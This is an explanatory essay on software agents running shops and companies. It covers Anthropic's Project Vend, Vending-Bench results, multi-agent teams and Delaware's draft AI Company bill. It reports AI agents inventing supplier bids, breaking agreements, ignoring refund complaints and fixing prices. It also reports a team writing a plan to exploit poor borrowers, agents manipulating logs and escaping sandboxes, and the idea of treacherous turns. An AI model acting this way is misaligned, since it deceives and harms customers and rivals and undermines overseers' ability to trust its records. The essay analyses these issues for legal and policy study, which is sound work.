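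The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic also added a supervising agent, acting as chief executive, that set sales targets and decided on requests to treat customers leniently.

The supervisor performed poorly as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night, on subjects such as "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite the supervisor.

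Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. When a customer proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, neither agent noticed a problem until a member of staff pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Cooper and Kagel's pairs of students gained from discussing a problem, but two copies of one model may learn little from each other.

Another new agent, which handled only custom merchandise, was more useful, partly because its job was clearly separate. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the shopkeeper research prices and delivery times before answering a request. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and staffing during the same period, and customers were growing tired of asking for discounts, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

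Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that software was managing seven real vending machines in the offices of several AI companies and related firms. The customers there are unusual because many enjoy trying to trick the software.

### A simulated year in business

A simulation allows closer comparisons between models because each faces the same conditions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and must handle dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

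Each model starts with $500. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average. According to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July 2026. That is about 18 per cent of the human estimate.

In a competitive version, several agents run rival machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with $3,200. Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that only Claude Fable 5 started price-fixing in an earlier contest between three models.

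Better behaviour may cost money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models but also performed worse. But it also did worse on a different Andon Labs benchmark, so it may just have been less capable at some kinds of work.

A single agent ran each of these machines, so software can behave badly in business without belonging to an organisation. A model that refuses to exploit borrowers when a bank asks it for a strategy may still cheat when told to make as much money as possible. The results of testing a single agent can therefore depend on the job, which complicates any comparison with a team.

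### Does the team have an aim of its own?

A single copy of Opus 4.1 refused to help the bank target poor borrowers, while a team of copies wrote a plan for doing so. The aim of raising lending profits came from the bank, and the team lacked the single copy's readiness to give up that aim when pursuing it would hurt people. The difference is therefore more accurately described as the loss of a restraint than as a new aim that none of the team's members has.

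The plan also had an individual author, the communication director. This agent was a copy of the same model, but it was responding to emails from willing colleagues as well as to the bank's request. A researcher could give those emails to a single agent and ask it for a final proposal. If it wrote much the same plan, she could explain the plan by what one agent had read, without attributing a mind to the team. She would still need to know how the team decided which emails reached the author.

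The news task is an even clearer case of harm without a harmful aim. In one run, 88 per cent of the articles that the team's program recommended were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent's program. The team's articles had 4.1 million views and the single agent's had 2.7 million. One agent had written in the team's documentation that the program should minimise misinformation, but the ranking code, written by another agent, put the articles with the highest misinformation scores near the top.

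The ranking formula didn't include views, even though the result looks like a team sacrificing truth for views. The program did well only because the misleading articles happened to be popular. It would have recommended them even if they had been unpopular, so under the causal test of collective agency it was not pursuing views.

The sepsis teams more plausibly have an aim, since they tried several methods and found cheaper ones. To test this, a researcher could make missed cases much more expensive and see whether the teams switched to methods that treat more patients. Even if they did, the aim of saving money would still have come from the task.

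In Project Vend, the shopkeeper agent was too generous both alone and with a supervisor agent, so adding the supervisor gave the shop no new aim. The research procedure did change the shop's decisions, as a written policy can in a human company, but people at Anthropic, not the agents, chose that procedure.

Like the lysine producers, software agents that fix prices and then break the agreement are not a single agent. But software agents can also cooperate on a much larger scale without anyone giving them a joint task. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of software agents had coordinated without any legal or assigned organisation.

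If the three friends who own the spare-parts shop replaced their agent with a team of agents, they couldn't use their supplier's tests of a single copy to predict how the team would treat customers. They would need to test the whole team on realistic orders and complaints. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier installed a new model, because one change of model nearly eliminated the gap between teams and single agents in some tasks.

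## Companies managed by software

The spare-parts shop has a human director because its owners registered it as a corporation, and Delaware allows only humans on a corporation's board. They could have chosen a *limited liability company*, or LLC, which needs no board. An LLC's *members*, who take the place of shareholders, decide who runs it in an *operating agreement* that they can write largely as they like. John Nay, who founded the legal software company Norm Ai, argued in *Science* in 2023 that nothing in several states' law clearly stops a software agent from running a company by itself. He and Delaware's Secretary of State repeat the claim in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

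### A company without members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern had gone further in 2014. He argued that software could direct a company that nobody owned:

1. A programmer forms an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She puts money into the company and gives the program access to it.
4. She resigns as a member.

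If the company survives the fourth step, the program can buy, sell and hire through it. The program still has no rights of its own, but the company has rights and must act as the program directs.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Delaware's LLC statute dissolves a company with no members unless a new member joins, normally within 90 days. The model statute that many other states follow has a similar rule, which Bayern thinks an operating agreement can override. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that these statutes are written throughout for LLCs with members, so a court is unlikely to read a gap in the drafting as permission for an LLC to have none. Bayern's alternative is a pair of LLCs, each the other's only member, so that tracing control from one to the other would never lead to a human being.

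Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He expected states and countries that compete for registration fees to leave the route open.

A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a more familiar attempt to run an organisation with software. Its rules are programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party keeps. Members usually vote with tokens they have bought, and the programs carry out the result. Wyoming began registering DAOs as LLCs in 2021. Its statute originally let founders choose management by algorithm, but only if somebody could update the algorithm.

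Most of these programs follow fixed steps, so a DAO is usually a group of voters whose decisions are carried out automatically. Even the voters may not have final control. In 2016 someone used a flaw in an early example, called The DAO, to take about $50 million in cryptocurrency. Its rules gave nobody the power to recover the money, but most operators of the underlying blockchain switched to a version of the record that returned it. A DAO can also be a legal person for some purposes without registering. In 2023 a federal court treated the Ooki DAO, a trading platform, as a "person" under US commodities law and ordered it to pay more than $640,000, after nobody appeared to defend it.

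Other states have tried to rule out legal personality for software, Idaho with a law passed in 2022 and Utah with one passed in 2024. Utah's law also covers bodies of water, so a river there cannot become a legal person as the Whanganui did. These laws hardly affect Bayern's argument, because in his scheme the legal person is the LLC. To block the scheme, a state would have to restrict who may run a company. An Ohio bill proposed in 2025 would do this by barring AI systems from management posts.

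### Delaware's draft

Delaware is considering a new kind of company for software to manage. After the state legislature passed a resolution on the subject, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to design a trial. The resulting draft bill of June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the *Artificial Intelligence Company*, or AIC.

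An AIC has exactly one member, either a human being or an ordinary Delaware company, and its manager must be a software agent. If an AIC loses its manager, its member has to run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days. An AIC without a member dissolves, and one AIC can't be the member of another, which rules out both of Bayern's routes. But the member could be a shell company, and the public certificate would then name the shell rather than its owner.

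According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*, the software agent could own assets and file lawsuits. Under the draft, however, the company owns the assets, and only the member may sue in its name.

The manager must record every action it takes. The company and the agent are presumed to know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. This is even broader than the American rule that pools what different employees know, because it covers facts that nobody has yet worked out. The shop couldn't escape liability for selling a dangerous oven part by showing that its program had never connected two complaints. The agent is also presumed to intend any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen.

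### What the member risks

The member has to keep the AIC *adequately capitalised*. The company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. It must also hold a minimum amount of cash set by the Secretary of State, and its assets must exceed its debts by more than that minimum. If the minimum were $100,000 and the shop owed its suppliers $60,000, it would need assets of more than $160,000, including at least $100,000 in cash.

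While the company meets this standard, the member is not liable merely because the AIC was the member's instrument or representative. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft counts a violation as wilful even if the offender only "should have known" that the law prohibited such conduct, so carelessness could be enough to make the member liable.

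TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* quotes the law professor Andrew Baker, who expects "an overly generous liability shield". Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, thinks it will encourage the use of riskier programs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Suppose a member puts $500,000 into an AIC whose business has a 90 per cent chance of earning $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of causing $20 million of harm. If the member can lose only its capital, its expected result is

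0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $0.5 million = $850,000

If it had to pay for all the harm, the result would be

0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $20 million = −$1.1 million

The same calculation applies to any company with limited liability. But in an ordinary company, a manager who personally injures or defrauds someone can be sued or prosecuted as well. An AIC may have no such person. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) makes this objection and adds that managers also have consciences and fear for their jobs and reputations.

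The draft may give the member less protection than its critics think. It requires the member to add whatever capital the AIC needs to stay adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this duty. If the shop had assets of $200,000 and a court ordered it to pay $5 million for a fire, the member would apparently have to add nearly $5 million. But under another clause, the AIC's debts are its own and the member isn't liable for them, even "by way of contribution", simply for being the member. If the duty to add capital prevails, limited liability does very little for a member with money; otherwise, Baker and Burns have a strong case. The bill's drafters should settle which clause prevails before anyone forms an AIC.

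If the member had a binding duty to add capital and was rich enough to meet it, the member's responsibility for financial harm would come close to the full responsibility that List wants a high-stakes system's legal representatives to accept. A shell company serving as the member would not have enough money to meet that duty.

### The trial and its critics

AICs could operate only in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from some of its rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company could run its test for up to 24 months. The sandbox would exclude banking. An AIC would have to tell its trading partners that the test is temporary and that Delaware doesn't endorse it.

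Each partner must be an organisation, so if the spare-parts shop joined the trial, it would have to deal only with repair firms and other businesses, not householders. Its three owners couldn't all be members of a new AIC, but their existing company could be its single member.

A committee with ten voting members would decide whom to admit, and each decision would need six votes. The Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would have one vote each. The Secretary of State would have another and would appoint two members, and the governor would appoint four. Delaware's governor also appoints the Secretary of State, so seven of the ten votes would depend directly or indirectly on one elected official. Applicants couldn't appeal a refusal.

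Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that software will do business regardless of the law, and that without a legal form it will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. The law professor David Hoffman, quoted in WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*, called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem". The existing spare-parts shop supports his point, because it can already let software run the business under a human director, and customers know whom to sue.

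Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue more convincingly that a supervised trial would produce evidence. But much of that evidence would come from records that the software agent writes about itself, and Fasken notes reports of agents manipulating their logs. The draft also keeps the records that companies submit to the committee from the public, although the committee must publish a final report. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told WHYY that the sandboxes agents have escaped from are technical ones, meaning sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware is proposing a legal one. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code. The comparison is fair, but legal rules for agents are of little use if regulators can't find out whether something has gone wrong.

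On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer. He was concerned that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions", and that hidden interests could use the rules to keep out competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including the Meyer administration's AI chat logs, by 9 November. Meyer pointed out that an election was five days away. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) report in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027, so Comer will lose the chair.

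The draft has no legal force yet. At the end of October, the AI Commission still had questions about it and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature, according to Delaware Public Media. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, described it in mid-November as still under consideration, and Fasken expects it to come up when the legislature returns in January 2027. The text may also have changed since June. Fasken describes limits, built into the software, that the agent must check before it acts, but the June draft has no such limits.

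### Which software agent acted?

An AIC's certificate identifies its member, but the draft doesn't explain how to tell one software agent from another. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man accepts his software agent's offer to speed up his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model, and sends smaller programs to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells the man that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The smaller programs no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

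The eighteen copies could count as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory. If the rival's model worked closely with them towards the same goal, perhaps it was part of the same agent too. We can't count agents by their hardware, because a single conversation with a language model may move between chips in several countries.

An agent's parts also change over time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call the program that carries out a language model's steps the *harness*, and the software that supplies the model's tools and memory the *scaffold*. The shop's supplier might replace the model in March, the harness in June and the scaffold in September. If a customer complains in October about advice from February, the shop's agent may have the same name and login as the one that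 gave the advice but none of the same parts.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identification connects an action to a human being who can be held responsible for it. For the customer's complaint, it's enough to know who owns the shop. *Thick* identification picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals, so that the law can give that agent a reason to behave differently. A fine won't deter if it falls on a different agent from the one that broke the law. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both kinds, because people won't be able to watch everything their software does.

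Their solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which humans own and software runs. An act counts as the company's only if it carries a digital certificate. The owner gives this certificate to a managing agent, which can pass limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to order stock but not to borrow money. Since the owners must be identifiable humans, each certified act can be traced to a person, which solves the thin problem more thoroughly than the Delaware draft does.

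Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives to solve the thick problem. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and these belong to the A-corp. A managing agent will therefore share control only with agents whose goals match its own. Managers that choose badly will lose the company's resources, and their companies will fail. The surviving companies should each pursue one coherent set of goals and take care to avoid fines. The law then deals with the company, so nobody has to decide whether eighteen copies controlling it are one agent or eighteen.

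This argument depends on strong competitive pressure. Human companies also need money and can go bankrupt, yet the retail chains with uniform prices survive while giving up millions of dollars in profit, and large companies survive with departments that work against each other. Selection also works only after some companies have failed, and a failing company may injure people first. An agent with no long-term goal may lack the incentive altogether. A program whose only goal is to finish today's orders has little reason to protect next year's computing budget.

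If all 401 shops became A-corps run by copies of the same program, and the copies shared a goal such as keeping prices high, they would have a reason to cooperate across company boundaries. They might then count as only one agent by the standard of coherent goals, and fining a single shop might not deter that agent. Separate owners would help only if they gave their copies different goals.

Arbel and colleagues also consider *treacherous turns*, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. Fines can deter an A-corp only while courts can seize its assets. An A-corp might be able to resist the courts if it became very rich, which the right to own property would allow.

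### Who has power over the shop

Suppose the three friends' existing company becomes the member of an AIC that sells parts to repair firms, with the same rented program as its manager. Under the June draft, four parties would have a say:

| Party | What it can decide | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The member | The company's purpose, its choice of agent and any lawsuits | The whole company, at any time |
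| The software agent | Prices, stock, contracts and when to pay out profits | Any deal that it handles |
| The program's supplier | How the program tends to behave in every shop | The service, if the contract allows it |
| The Secretary of State and the committee | Admission, minimum capital and exemptions from other laws | The trial, and the company with it |

The member can dissolve the company whenever it likes, but the power to close a shop is a crude way to influence its prices. If the friends still read one report a month, the agent will have made thousands of decisions before they can object to the first. The state's power is even cruder, because officials can end the test but can't tell the agent which supplier to use.

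An analyst can tell whose aims the company follows by checking what happens when one party changes and the others stay the same. If the friends send the agent new instructions every week and it follows them, the company is their instrument, like the shell company, and need not be counted separately. If the supplier updates the program and delivery charges rise in all 401 shops on the same day, without any owner asking for it, the supplier has the power over those charges.

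The company has a better claim to be an agent if its conduct survives both kinds of change. Suppose the shop has built up records of which manufacturers send faulty seals and rules for when to stop buying from them. The friends then switch to a different supplier's program. The new program reads the records, keeps avoiding the same manufacturer, and starts buying from it again when test results improve. Neither the friends nor either program's developer chose that policy. It belongs to the company, as did the food company's buying policy, which outlasted two chief executives. If the new program ignores the records, the old policy belonged to the old program.

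None of this determines whether the AIC shields its member. Whether a company follows its own policy or obeys the friends' every instruction, it shields them if they collect its profits and leave its victims unpaid, but not if they have to cover all its losses. A repair firm that wants lower prices needs to know whose aims the shop follows, but if a faulty part burns down the firm's workshop, the firm needs to know who has to pay for the damage.
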